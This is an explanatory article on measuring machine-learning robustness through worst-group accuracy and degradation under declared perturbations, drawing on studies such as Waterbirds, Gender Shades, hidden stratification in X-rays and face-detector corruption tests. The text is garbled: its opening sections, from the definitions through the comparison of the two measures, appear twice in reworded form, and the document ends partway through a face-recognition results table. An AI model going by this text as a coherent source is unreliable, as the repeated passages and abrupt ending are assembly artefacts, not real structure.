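# Worst-group performance and degradation under declared perturbations as measures of machine-learning robustness

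## What are worst-group performance and degradation under declared perturbations?

Worst-group performance and degradation under declared perturbations are two measures of a machine-learning model's robustness. Worst-group performance is the model's score on whichever of several named groups in the test data it handles worst. Degradation under declared perturbations is how much the model's score drops when testers alter the inputs in ways they chose beforehand. Researchers report both alongside the ordinary test score, which is an average over all the test data and can stay high even when the model fails on a small part of that data or on slightly altered inputs.

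Robustness is a looser term. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, define it as a trained model's capacity to keep predicting reliably under "specified changes" in its input data, so the definition depends on saying which changes are meant. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, make the same point about the European Union's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be robust without specifying how to measure robustness. They distinguish robustness *of what* (which aspect of performance has to hold steady) from robustness *to what* (which changes it has to withstand). A claim that a model is robust is incomplete unless it specifies both.

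### The terms

A test set is a collection of examples that developers keep out of training, each with a label that gives the correct answer. A model's accuracy is the share of examples on which its output matches the label. Other scores can replace accuracy. Tamponi and colleagues mention shoplifter detection, where an operator may care more about recall (the share of actual shoplifters the system catches) than about false alarms.

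An attribute is a recorded property of an example other than its label, such as the background of a photograph or the language of a question. A group is a named part of the test data defined by an attribute, a label or both. In CelebA, a widely used set of celebrity photographs, models learn to predict whether a person's hair is blond. The attribute is gender, so the labels and attributes combine to make four groups. Rudner, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the GAP*, report that the data are 44% non-blond women, 14% blond women, 41% non-blond men and 1% blond men. With so few blond men, a model can score well by treating a male face as evidence that the hair is not blond. This link is a spurious correlation, meaning that the attribute and label are related in the training data but may not be in use. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, write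 a group defined by both label and attribute as g = (y, a), where y is the label and a is the attribute. A subpopulation shift occurs when a model is used on data that contain the same groups in different proportions from the training data.

A perturbation is a change to the input, or to the conditions under which a system operates, after which the correct answer should stay the same or change in a way the tester knows in advance. For example, blurring a photograph of a cat should not change its correct label, while adding "not" to "the film was good" should reverse a model's classification of the sentence.

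Perturbations of one kind form a family, and severity is the strength of the change. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built the ImageNet-C test set from 15 types of image corruption, including motion blur, fog and JPEG compression, each at five severities. Severity is harder to define for language agents (language models that carry out tasks by calling software tools), because a paraphrase has no natural measure of strength. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) uses levels of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for changes to the task description. Level 0.1 substitutes synonyms, 0.2 adds reordering and distracting text, and 0.3 adds paraphrase and corrections. A separate scale sets how often tool calls fail, up to 25–30% at the highest setting.

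Testers declare a perturbation by fixing it and writing it down before they test the model. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted a standard set of perturbations to prevent "moving goal posts and result cherry picking". Declaring also distinguishes these tests from adversarial attacks, in which someone searches for the change that does the most damage to one particular model. An attacker can state in advance how large the change may be, but not what it will be, since that depends on the model.

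### The formulas

Suppose a test set divides into m groups that do not overlap and that together cover all of it. Let p₁, p₂, …, pₘ be the groups' shares of the test set and a₁, a₂, …, aₘ the model's accuracy on each. Then:

average accuracy = p₁a₁ + p₂a₂ + … + pₘaₘ

worst-group accuracy (WGA) = the smallest of a₁, a₂, …, aₘ

Average accuracy is the fraction of correct answers over the whole test set, so each group counts in proportion to its size. WGA does not weight groups by size. Rudner and colleagues define WGA over the groups present in the test data, so a group with no test examples has no accuracy and cannot be the worst group.

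Some published averages weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training data instead of the test data. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made a dataset called Waterbirds by pasting cut-out birds onto photographs of land or water. In their training data, 95% of waterbirds have water behind them. In the test data, they split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds, because the rare combinations would otherwise have had too few pictures to measure. This gave the test set a different mixture from the training set, so they used the training shares as weights when computing average accuracy. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) follows the same rule. Two papers that use different weights can therefore report different average accuracies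 for the same outputs on the same pictures.

For perturbations, the tester runs the model twice, on the unchanged test inputs (clean accuracy) and on the same inputs after the change (perturbed accuracy):

absolute drop = clean accuracy − perturbed accuracy

accuracy ratio = perturbed accuracy ÷ clean accuracy

The drop is in percentage points, and the ratio is the fraction of its clean accuracy that the model keeps. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2019) uses the ratio as its robustness score and always names the perturbation it applies to. *Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2020) uses the same score. In the 2020 experiments, an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, a common image-recognition network, had a ratio of 0.80 under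 JPEG compression and 0.41 under motion blur, averaged over five severities. Its clean accuracy was about 73%, so its accuracy under motion blur was roughly 30%.

Laugros and colleagues point out that an untrained model that answers at random is as accurate on corrupted inputs as on clean ones, so its ratio is 1 and it looks perfectly robust. They compare ratios only between models with similar clean accuracy. In general, the ratio should be reported with the clean accuracy.

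In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) apply the same ratio to agents. They calculate it separately for tool faults, changes in the working environment (such as a database returning its fields in a different order) and paraphrased instructions. They cap it at 1, so an agent gets no extra credit for doing better after a paraphrase. Some other formulas divide by a reference model's errors.

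### Two models compared

The numbers can diverge, as an invented example shows. Two models read road signs from dashboard photographs. The test set has 10,000 photographs, grouped by lighting.

| | Share of test set | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 70% | 98% | 94% |
| Overcast | 20% | 95% | 94% |
| Dusk | 8% | 90% | 92% |
| Night | 2% | 40% | 85% |
| **Average accuracy** | | 95.6% | 93.7% |
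| **Worst-group accuracy** | | 40% | 85% |
| **Accuracy under declared blur** | | 76.5% | 84.3% |
| **Absolute drop** | | 19.1 points | 9.4 points |
| **Accuracy ratio** | | 0.80 | 0.90 |

Model A's average is 0.70 × 98 + 0.20 × 95 + 0.08 × 90 + 0.02 × 40 = 68.6 + 19.0 + 7.2 + 0.8 = 95.6. The same sum for B gives 93.7 after rounding. A reads 9,560 signs correctly and B reads 9,366, so anyone choosing by the average would take A. But of the 200 night pictures, A reads only 80 correctly, while B reads 170. A misreads 60% of the night pictures, but they make up only 2% of the data, so these errors lower its average accuracy by 1.2 points, and its lead in daylight more than makes up for that.

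The ranking by average depends on the night group's share of the test set. If that share grows while the other three groups keep the same proportions to one another, the two averages are equal at about 6%, and B's is higher beyond that. The models and their WGAs stay the same throughout.

The testers then blur all 10,000 pictures, using a type and strength of blur they specified in advance. A's accuracy falls from 95.6% to 76.5% and B's from 93.7% to 84.3%, so B keeps about nine tenths of its clean accuracy and A about eight tenths. B does better on both measures here, but a model can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, it could read night signs as well as any others but lose much of its accuracy under blur.

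### What the measures share and how they differ

To calculate either measure, a tester names a set of conditions, scores the model under each, and combines the scores into one number. For WGA, the conditions are the groups, and the tester takes the minimum because changing the proportions of the groups cannot lower overall accuracy below it. For degradation, the conditions are perturbations at stated severities, and the tester usually takes the mean and compares it with the score on clean data.

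These pairings are conventions, and testers can swap them. They can average the group accuracies with equal weight to get group-balanced accuracy, which is about 81% for model A and 91% for model B. They can also report the result for the most damaging perturbation on a declared list. In either case, the number has no meaning without the list of groups or perturbations it covers. Adding a group can only lower WGA or leave it unchanged, whereas adding a perturbation can raise or lower the mean over perturbations.

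The measures also differ in their baseline. WGA is a level of accuracy, so a model that is bad at everything has a low WGA. The drop and the ratio compare a model with its own clean score, so a model that guesses at random can appear robust.

I think the deeper difference, though, lies in where the test examples come from.

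## What are worst-group performance and degradation under declared perturbations?

Worst-group performance and degradation under declared perturbations are two measures of how robust a machine-learning model is. Worst-group performance is the model's score on the named group within the test data that it handles worst. Degradation under declared perturbations is how much the model's score drops when testers alter the inputs in ways they chose beforehand. Researchers report both alongside the ordinary test score, which is an average over all the test data and can stay high even when the model fails on a small part of the data or on slightly altered inputs.

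Robustness is a looser term. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a trained model's capacity to keep predicting reliably under "specified changes" in its input data, so the definition depends on stating which changes are meant. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about the European Union's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be robust without fixing how to measure robustness. It separates robustness *of what* (which aspect of performance has to hold steady) from robustness *to what* (which changes it has to withstand), and simply calling a model robust specifies neither.

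### The terms

A test set is a collection of examples that developers keep out of training and for which they know the correct answers, called labels. A model's accuracy is the share of examples on which its output matches the label. Other scores can replace accuracy. Tamponi and colleagues mention shoplifter detection, where an operator may care more about recall, the share of actual shoplifters that the system catches, than about false alarms.

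An attribute is a recorded property of an example other than its label, such as the background of a photograph or the language of a question. A group is a named part of the test data defined by an attribute, a label or both. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) writes a group defined by both as a pair, g = (y, a), where y is the label and a the attribute. A common example is CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs on which models learn to predict hair colour. The label is blond or not blond, and the attribute is gender. *Mind the GAP* (Rudner, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the shares of the four resulting groups as 44% non-blond women, 14% blond women, 41% non-blond men and 1% blond men. With so few blond men in the data, a model can score well by treating a male face as evidence of dark hair. This is a spurious correlation, a link between attribute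 and label that holds in the training data but need not hold in use. A subpopulation shift occurs when the model is later used on data that contain the same groups in different proportions.

A perturbation is a change to a system's input or operating conditions that should either leave the correct answer the same or change it in a way known in advance. For example, a photograph of a cat should still be labeled "cat" after it is blurred. Adding "not" to "the film was good" should reverse a model's verdict on the sentence.

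A family is a set of perturbations of one kind, and severity is how strong a perturbation is. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built a test set called ImageNet-C from 15 types of image corruption, including motion blur, fog and JPEG compression, each at five severities. Severity is harder to define for language agents (language models that carry out tasks by calling software tools), because a paraphrase has no natural strength. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) uses levels of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for changes to the task description. Level 0.1 substitutes synonyms, 0.2 adds reordering and distracting text, and 0.3 adds paraphrase and corrections. A separate scale sets how often the tools fail, up to 25–30% of calls at the highest setting.

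A declared perturbation is one that testers fixed and wrote down before they tested the model. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted a standard set of perturbations partly to prevent "moving goal posts and result cherry picking". Declared perturbations differ from adversarial attacks, in which someone searches for the change that does the most damage to a particular model. An attacker can state in advance how large the change may be, but not what it will be, because that depends on the model.

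### The formulas

Suppose a test set divides into m groups that do not overlap and that together cover all of it. Let p₁, p₂, …, pₘ be the groups' shares of the test set and a₁, a₂, …, aₘ the model's accuracy on each. Then:

average accuracy = p₁a₁ + p₂a₂ + … + pₘaₘ

worst-group accuracy (WGA) = the smallest of a₁, a₂, …, aₘ

Average accuracy is the fraction of correct answers over the whole test set, so it weights each group by its size. Worst-group accuracy (WGA) does not weight groups by size. Rudner and colleagues define WGA over the groups present in the test data, so a group with no test examples has no accuracy and cannot be the worst group.

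Published average accuracies do not always weight groups by their share of the test set. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made the Waterbirds dataset by pasting cut-out birds onto photographs of land or water. In the training data, 95% of waterbirds have water backgrounds. In the test data, they split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds so that the rare combinations would have enough pictures to measure. Because the test mixture therefore differs from the training mixture, they weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training data when computing the average. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) uses the same weighting. Two papers can report different average accuracies for the same outputs on the same pictures if one uses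 training shares and the other uses test shares.

For perturbations, the tester runs the model twice, on the unchanged test inputs (clean accuracy) and on the same inputs after the change (perturbed accuracy):

absolute drop = clean accuracy − perturbed accuracy

accuracy ratio = perturbed accuracy ÷ clean accuracy

The drop is measured in percentage points, and the ratio is the fraction of its clean accuracy that the model keeps. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici use the ratio as their robustness score in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019), where they always attach it to a named perturbation, and again in *Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training* (2020). In the 2020 experiments, an ordinary ResNet-50, a common image-recognition network, had a ratio of 0.80 under JPEG compression and 0.41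 under motion blur, averaged over five severity levels. Its clean accuracy was about 73%, so its accuracy under motion blur was roughly 30%.

Laugros and colleagues point out that an untrained model that answers at random is just as accurate on corrupted inputs as on clean ones, so its ratio is 1 and it looks perfectly robust. They compare ratios only between models with similar clean accuracy. In general, the ratio should be reported with the model's clean accuracy.

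Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, apply the same ratio to agents. They calculate it separately for tool faults, for changes in the working environment (such as a database returning its fields in a different order) and for paraphrased instructions. They also cap it at 1, so an agent gets no extra credit for doing better after a paraphrase. Some other formulas divide by a reference model's errors.

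### Two models compared

To see how far the numbers can diverge, suppose two models read road signs from dashboard photographs. The test set has 10,000 pictures, grouped by lighting.

| | Share of test set | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 70% | 98% | 94% |
| Overcast | 20% | 95% | 94% |
| Dusk | 8% | 90% | 92% |
| Night | 2% | 40% | 85% |
| Average accuracy | | 95.6% | 93.7% |
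| Worst-group accuracy | | 40% | 85% |
| Accuracy under declared blur | | 76.5% | 84.3% |
| Absolute drop | | 19.1 points | 9.4 points |
| Accuracy ratio | | 0.80 | 0.90 |

Model A's average is 0.70 × 98 + 0.20 × 95 + 0.08 × 90 + 0.02 × 40 = 68.6 + 19.0 + 7.2 + 0.8 = 95.6. Model B's, calculated the same way, rounds to 93.7. Out of 10,000 pictures, A reads 9,560 signs correctly and B reads 9,366, so anyone choosing by the average would take A. But only 200 of the pictures show night scenes, and A reads 80 of those correctly, while B reads 170.

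Which model has the higher average depends on how rare night is. If night's share grows while the other three groups keep the same proportions to one another, the two averages are equal when night makes up about 6% of the test set, and B's is higher beyond that. The models and their WGAs stay the same throughout.

The testers then blur all 10,000 pictures, using a type and strength of blur they wrote down in advance. A's accuracy falls from 95.6% to 76.5% and B's from 93.7% to 84.3%, so B keeps about nine tenths of its clean accuracy and A about eight tenths. Both measures favour B here, but they can disagree, since a model could read night signs as well as any others and still lose much of its accuracy under blur, or keep its accuracy under blur but misread signs at night.

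### What the measures share and how they differ

For both measures, a tester names a set of conditions, scores the model under each, and reduces the scores to one number. For worst-group accuracy (WGA), the conditions are the groups and the number is the lowest group accuracy. This minimum is useful because overall accuracy cannot fall below it, however the groups are re-mixed. For degradation, the conditions are perturbations at stated severities, and the tester usually averages the scores and compares the mean with the score on unperturbed data.

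These pairings are conventions, and testers can swap them. They can average the group accuracies with equal weight to get group-balanced accuracy, which is about 81% for model A and 91% for model B. They can also report the most damaging perturbation on a declared list. Readers can't interpret either number without the list of groups or perturbations used. Adding a group can only lower WGA or leave it unchanged, whereas adding a perturbation can move a mean in either direction.

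Worst-group accuracy (WGA) measures absolute accuracy, so a model that is bad at everything has a low WGA. The drop and the ratio compare a model's perturbed score with its own clean score, so a model that guesses at random can appear robust because its accuracy is about the same on both.

More fundamentally, the two measures differ in where their test examples come from. Worst-group performance re-weights existing examples. A's WGA gives all the weight to the night pictures and none to the others, so the tester can compute it without new pictures or another run of the model. To measure degradation under perturbations, the tester has to make new examples from old ones and run the model again.

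To test the effect of darkness, the testers can use the 200 real night pictures or darken the 7,000 daylight pictures with software. The night pictures may differ from the daylight ones in other ways, such as the roads they show or the glare of headlights, so a low score on them does not show that darkness is the cause. Each darkened picture can be compared with its original, which shows the same sign, so any drop in score must come from the darkening. However, software darkening may not look much like real night.

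Some datasets fall near the boundary between group tests and perturbation tests. Waterbirds consists of artificial composites, but Sagawa and colleagues place each bird on only one background and compare different birds across backgrounds, so it tests performance across groups. It would have tested a perturbation if they had put every bird on both backgrounds and compared the two versions.

### Robustness Gym

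*Robustness Gym* (Goel, Rajani and colleagues, 2021) combines group tests and perturbation tests in one toolkit for language models. Goel and colleagues found that existing tools each supported only some of four kinds of evaluation: subpopulations (groups), transformations (perturbations), adversarial attacks, and separate evaluation sets. In Robustness Gym, all four produce a "slice", a collection of examples on which to score the model. Film reviews of under 50 words are one slice, and reviews with synonyms swapped in are another. Since a slice is only a set of examples, a tester can also combine the operations, for instance by perturbing the members of a single group. Goel and colleagues recommend subpopulations to testers who are short of computing power, because these tests can reuse predictions the model has already made.

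They tried the toolkit in a three-hour session with a member of the team behind Salesforce's commercial sentiment system, which judges whether a text is positive or negative. They ran 172 subpopulations, four transformations and one outside dataset. The team's main concern was bias, but the system performed no worse than average on subpopulations built around nine identity words. On some topics, performance was up to 18% lower. Simulated typing errors and paraphrases reduced it by 6%, and the outside dataset by 5%. The session was exploratory rather than a declared test, because the participants chose each round of slices after seeing the previous results. Among 172 groups, a few low scores will also occur by chance. This kind of exercise is useful for finding groups to name in advance next time.

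Such software may no longer be maintained, so it is worth checking before adopting it. Owotogbe and colleagues, who mention Robustness Gym among the available tools, examined 28 repositories of robustness software. On 21 January 2026, they classified five as active, one as archived and 22 as inactive, meaning the main branch had received no new code for 180 days.

### Measuring robustness and improving it

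Many of these tools also contain defences, which are methods for increasing robustness and are easy to confuse with measures of it. Testing a model on blurred pictures measures its robustness, while training it on blurred pictures is a way to increase it. The phrase "worst group" is used for both measures and methods. WGA is a test score, while group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) is a way of training. Standard training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the model's average loss (the numerical penalty for its errors) on the training data. Group DRO minimises the loss on whichever group has the highest loss.

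Sagawa and colleagues trained networks on CelebA with both methods and compared their WGA. With the usual settings, both methods had a WGA of 41.1%. The networks had fitted the training photographs almost perfectly, including those of blond men, so group DRO had no poorly performing group to improve during training. The failure appeared only on new photographs. The researchers then added a strong penalty on large parameter values, which kept the networks from fitting the training data so closely. WGA was then 37.8% for standard training and 86.7% for group DRO, with average accuracies of 95.8% and 93.5%, respectively. Training for the worst group is therefore no evidence that the group does well, and someone still has to measure its accuracy on test data.

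If developers train a model on the same blur that the testers declared, a small drop in performance under that blur is weak evidence about how the model handles any other alteration. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the ImageNet-C corruptions and ask researchers to state clearly whether they have done so.

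## What does an average score hide?

In the road-sign example, model A misread 60% of the night pictures and still averaged 95.6%. If it had misread all of them, it would have averaged 94.8%. The average and a group's share of the test set determine the lowest accuracy the group could have, which is often zero for small groups.

### How low one group can score

Let a be the average accuracy, p the group's share of the test set, g the model's accuracy on the group and r its accuracy on everything else. Then:

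a = p·g + (1 − p)·r

g = (a − (1 − p)·r) ÷ p

For a fixed average, g is lowest when r is highest, and r cannot exceed 1. Setting r = 1 gives:

lowest possible g = 1 − (1 − a) ÷ p

Here 1 − a is the model's overall error rate. If the group's share is no larger than the error rate, the formula gives zero or less, and the model could be wrong on every member of the group. For example, a model with 95% average accuracy makes 500 errors in 10,000 examples, and those errors could include every member of a group of 500.

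| Group's share of test set | Lowest possible accuracy at a 90% average | At a 95% average | At a 99% average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| 10% | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| 20% | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| 50% | 80% | 90% | 98% |

Raising average accuracy from 95% to 99% raises the lowest possible accuracy for a group that makes up 5% of the test data from 0% to 80%, but a group that makes up 1% could still have 0% accuracy. These minimums occur only if all the model's errors fall in one group. Errors are usually more spread out, but the average alone doesn't show how much.

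### When the better model has the lower average

The mix of groups in a test set can also reverse a comparison between models. Suppose model X gets 90% of one group right and 60% of another, while model Y gets 85% and 55%. One laboratory tests X on equal numbers from each group, so X averages 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 60 = 75%. Another laboratory tests Y on a set with 90% from the easier group and 10% from the harder one, so Y averages 0.9 × 85 + 0.1 × 55 = 82%. Y appears to be seven points ahead, although X is five points better on both groups. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

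This reversal differs from the road-sign example, in which A and B swapped places because each was better in some lighting. X beats Y by five points whenever both face the same mixture, so Y can score higher only if the two are tested on different mixtures. This is mainly a risk when people compare published scores from different sources. A change of mixture can also mislead someone who follows one model over time. X's average would rise from 75% to 87% if its test set changed from the first mixture to the second, even though the model stayed the same.

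Publishing the group accuracies would expose the problem in both cases, but only if somebody has recorded which example belongs to which group.

### Hidden groups in medical images

Often nobody has. A label such as "lung cancer" covers several kinds of tumour that look different on a scan, and a test set that records only the label gives no way to score the model on each kind. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, called this hidden stratification and tried three ways of measuring it:

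- In schema completion, someone writes a fuller list of subclasses in advance and labels the test data accordingly. Experts can agree on the list beforehand, but the method misses any subclass they leave out.
- In error auditing, a reviewer looks through the model's mistakes for a recognisable pattern. This takes less labour, but the reviewer has to notice the pattern, which is hard if the subclass is rare.
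- In algorithmic measurement, software sorts the examples into clusters and looks for clusters with many errors, and a person then works out what those clusters contain.

They applied schema completion to pelvic X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital. An existing model for detecting hip fractures had a sensitivity of 98.1%, the share of real fractures it caught. A radiologist sorted the 643 fractures by location and appearance. Sensitivity was 91.1% on 81 cervical fractures (those through the neck of the thigh bone) and 90.0% on 38 subtle fractures, presumably the ones where a doctor would most want help. Under the bound, the model could have missed about a third of the subtle fractures with the same overall sensitivity.

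The second dataset, MURA, contains bone and joint X-rays labelled only as normal or abnormal. The score was AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random abnormal image above a random normal one, so guessing gives 0.5. AUC was 0.91 overall, 0.98 for images showing metal hardware and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. Poor labels may explain part of the low score, since the original labels marked only 60% of the degenerative cases as abnormal. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues doubt that this gap matters much to patients, because degenerative disease is rarely urgent or unexpected.

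They were much more worried about the third dataset, CXR14, a collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. One of its labels is pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Doctors usually treat it with a tube called a chest drain, and 80% of the pneumothorax images in the test set showed one. While auditing the errors of a widely copied model, a radiologist noticed that many of the cases it missed had no drain. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. The correlation between drains and the label is spurious, because a drain is a sign of treatment and not of the disease. The model did worse on untreated patients, whose lives are most at risk.

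Clustering separated the cases with chest drains fairly well on CXR14, where drains appeared in 84% of the low-error cluster and 17% of the high-error cluster. However, it found little on MURA.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets, a round figure that depends on the metric. The two pneumothorax groups differ by 0.17 in AUC, but by 30 points in positive predictive value, the share of the model's positive calls that are right. That share is 90% with a drain and 60% without. A single radiologist labeled the drains, so some labels may be wrong, but the gap seems too large for labeling errors to explain.

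Hidden groups can be defined by more than disease. *Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology* (Homeyer, Geißler and colleagues, 2022) also lists staining, image artefacts and scanner type as possible subsets. For language models, the rare cases include little-documented facts. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews evidence that larger models improve mostly on common facts. It cites the MIMIC-RD study, in which open-source models failed to predict about 60% of rare diseases even when the prompt included the relevant symptoms.

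### Gender Shades

A group can also go unmeasured even when it is easy to see who belongs to it. In 2017, Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ all sold software that labelled a face as male or female, and none of them published its accuracy on existing benchmarks. Those benchmarks would have been a poor guide to accuracy on darker-skinned people. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) found that 79.6% of the people in one benchmark (IJB-A) and 86.2% in another (Adience) had lighter skin. Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced test set from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and had a dermatologist classify each person's skin type.

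| | Share of test set | Microsoft error rate | Face++ error rate | IBM error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 100% | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

The 6.0% error rate that Buolamwini and Gebru report for Face++ on lighter-skinned women looks wrong, because their figures for all women and for all lighter-skinned people both imply a rate between 9% and 10%. Correcting it would not change which group does worst.

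Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the test set and between 61% and 72% of the errors. IBM's software was 87.9% accurate overall, so its accuracy on a group of their size could have been as low as about 43%. Its actual accuracy on them was 65.3%, roughly halfway between that minimum and the overall score.

The results also show how much the average depends on who is in the test set. Darker-skinned women are only 4.4% of IJB-A, while lighter-skinned men are 59.4%. If IBM's error rate for each of the four groups stayed the same on IJB-A, its overall error rate would fall from 12% to about 5%.

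A score for one group can hide failures in the same way, because it is also an average. IBM's error rate was 20.3% for all women and 22.4% for all darker-skinned people, but 34.7% for darker-skinned women.

The gap in error rates could reflect photo quality, since the European photographs tended to have higher resolution and included most of the lighter-skinned people. Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on only the 437 South African members, whose photographs were more consistent and whose skin types varied most. Microsoft's software made no errors there on men or lighter-skinned women, but misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women. Differences in photographs between countries therefore can't fully account for the gap. Darker skin may still not be the direct cause, since it could be correlated with facial shapes or styles of dress that were rare in the training data.

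### A police audit from 2025

The Gender Shades figures describe software from 2017 and are no guide to what those companies sell now. In a more recent audit for the Home Office, the National Physical Laboratory (2025) found large differences between groups in Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5, which British police use to search for faces in the Police National Database. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* reports about 25,000 such searches a month.

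In facial recognition, the false positive identification rate is the share of searches for a person who is not in the database that still return a match. Quinn's *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias* gives this rate as 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. If, for illustration, 90% of such searches were for white people and 5% for each of the other two groups, the overall rate would be about 0.5%. That looks low, but over 90% of the false matches would come from the 10% of searches for Asian or Black people.

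These rates come from a lower accuracy setting of the software, according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*, and the audit confines the problem to "a limited set of circumstances". The Home Office responded that it had bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant bias" and planned to test it in early 2026. A small test can miss a real difference, so how reassuring this is depends on the number of searches in the test.

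### One bad perturbation among fifteen

A mean over perturbations can hide a failure just as a mean over examples can. ImageNet-C has 15 corruptions with equal weight in the mean, so if none of them raises accuracy, the drop under a single corruption can be up to fifteen times the mean drop. A model with 80% clean accuracy and a mean drop of five points might lose five points under every corruption, or it might lose nothing under fourteen of them and 75 points under the last, such as fog, where its accuracy would be 5%. The mean is the same in both cases, but the difference matters to someone who wants to use the model outdoors.

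Differences in practice are less extreme but still large. The ResNet-50 that Laugros and colleagues tested kept about twice as much of its accuracy under JPEG compression as under motion blur. Averaging over severities loses more information, because a model that stays accurate at the first three levels and fails at the fifth can have the same mean as one whose accuracy declines steadily.

Even an average over one kind of corruption can mislead. In *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection*, Dooley, Wei and colleagues (2022) applied the ImageNet-C corruptions to photographs from four datasets and tested six face detectors, which draw a box around each face. Three detectors were commercial, from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and three were academic. On one dataset, all six detectors did worst under zoom blur and best under glass blur, which imitates looking through frosted glass. A single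 score for blur would combine these best and worst results.

### Corruptions that hurt some groups more

Dooley and colleagues ran the face-detection experiment mainly to find out whether the same corruption affects some people more than others. They made 75 corrupted copies of each of 66,662 photographs, one for every corruption at every severity. They then compared the boxes that a detector drew on each corrupted copy with those it drew on the original.

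Every detector did worse on older people than on middle-aged people, on every dataset that allowed the comparison. On the one dataset with skin-type labels, all six detectors did worse on darker skin, and five of the six did worse in dim light. In 19 of 24 combinations of detector and dataset, corruption had more effect on photographs of people who looked masculine. *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (2021), an earlier version of the work, gives rough sizes of these gaps for the three commercial detectors, using one example dataset for each gap. Errors were about 25% more likely for the oldest people than for the youngest, 25% more likely for people with darker skin, 20% more likely for people who looked masculine and 60% more likely in dim light.

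The gender result is the opposite of the one in Gender Shades, where the software did worse on women. The two results don't conflict, because the tasks are different, but a tester can't assume that the group with the lowest clean accuracy will also lose the most accuracy under corruption. Dooley and colleagues suggest that hair might make women's heads take up more of the picture, though they had no data to check this.

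The method treats the detector's output on the original photograph as correct, so it measures how much corruption changes the output, not how often the output is right. A detector that already draws the wrong box around many older faces would get a perfect score for drawing the same wrong box after corruption. The real gaps could be larger or smaller than the reported ones.

Degrading images can widen the gap between groups for one type of error and narrow it for another. In *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025) generated artificial faces, degraded them by varying contrast, brightness, motion blur, head angle and resolution, and searched for each face in a gallery of 167. As the images got worse, the software missed more true matches, and the gaps between race and gender groups in missed matches grew. False matches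 were most common near the original image quality, and the gaps in false matches shrank as quality fell. A tester who measured only false matches would conclude that degradation makes the software fairer. The experiment tightly controlled image quality, but another program assigned the race and gender labels, and Cuellar and colleagues assumed the labels were correct.

*Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data* (2026) reports false matches by group on photographs of real people. A false match occurs when the model accepts photographs of two different people as showing the same person. The testers shrank one photograph in each pair to a set width and enlarged it again, which removes fine detail. They kept the model's acceptance threshold fixed throughout. The table gives results for a model trained on ordinary high-resolution images and uses the dataset's group names. The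 last row is the simple mean of the rows above it.

| False match rate | Original resolution | 56 pixels | 28 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| African | 0.74% | 0.77% | 0.33% |
| Asian | 0.27% | 0.43% | 0.13% |
| Caucasian | 0.07% | 0.03% | 0.00% |
| Indian | 0.37% | 0.23% | 0.13% |
| Mean of the four groups | 0.36% | 0.37% | 0.15% |

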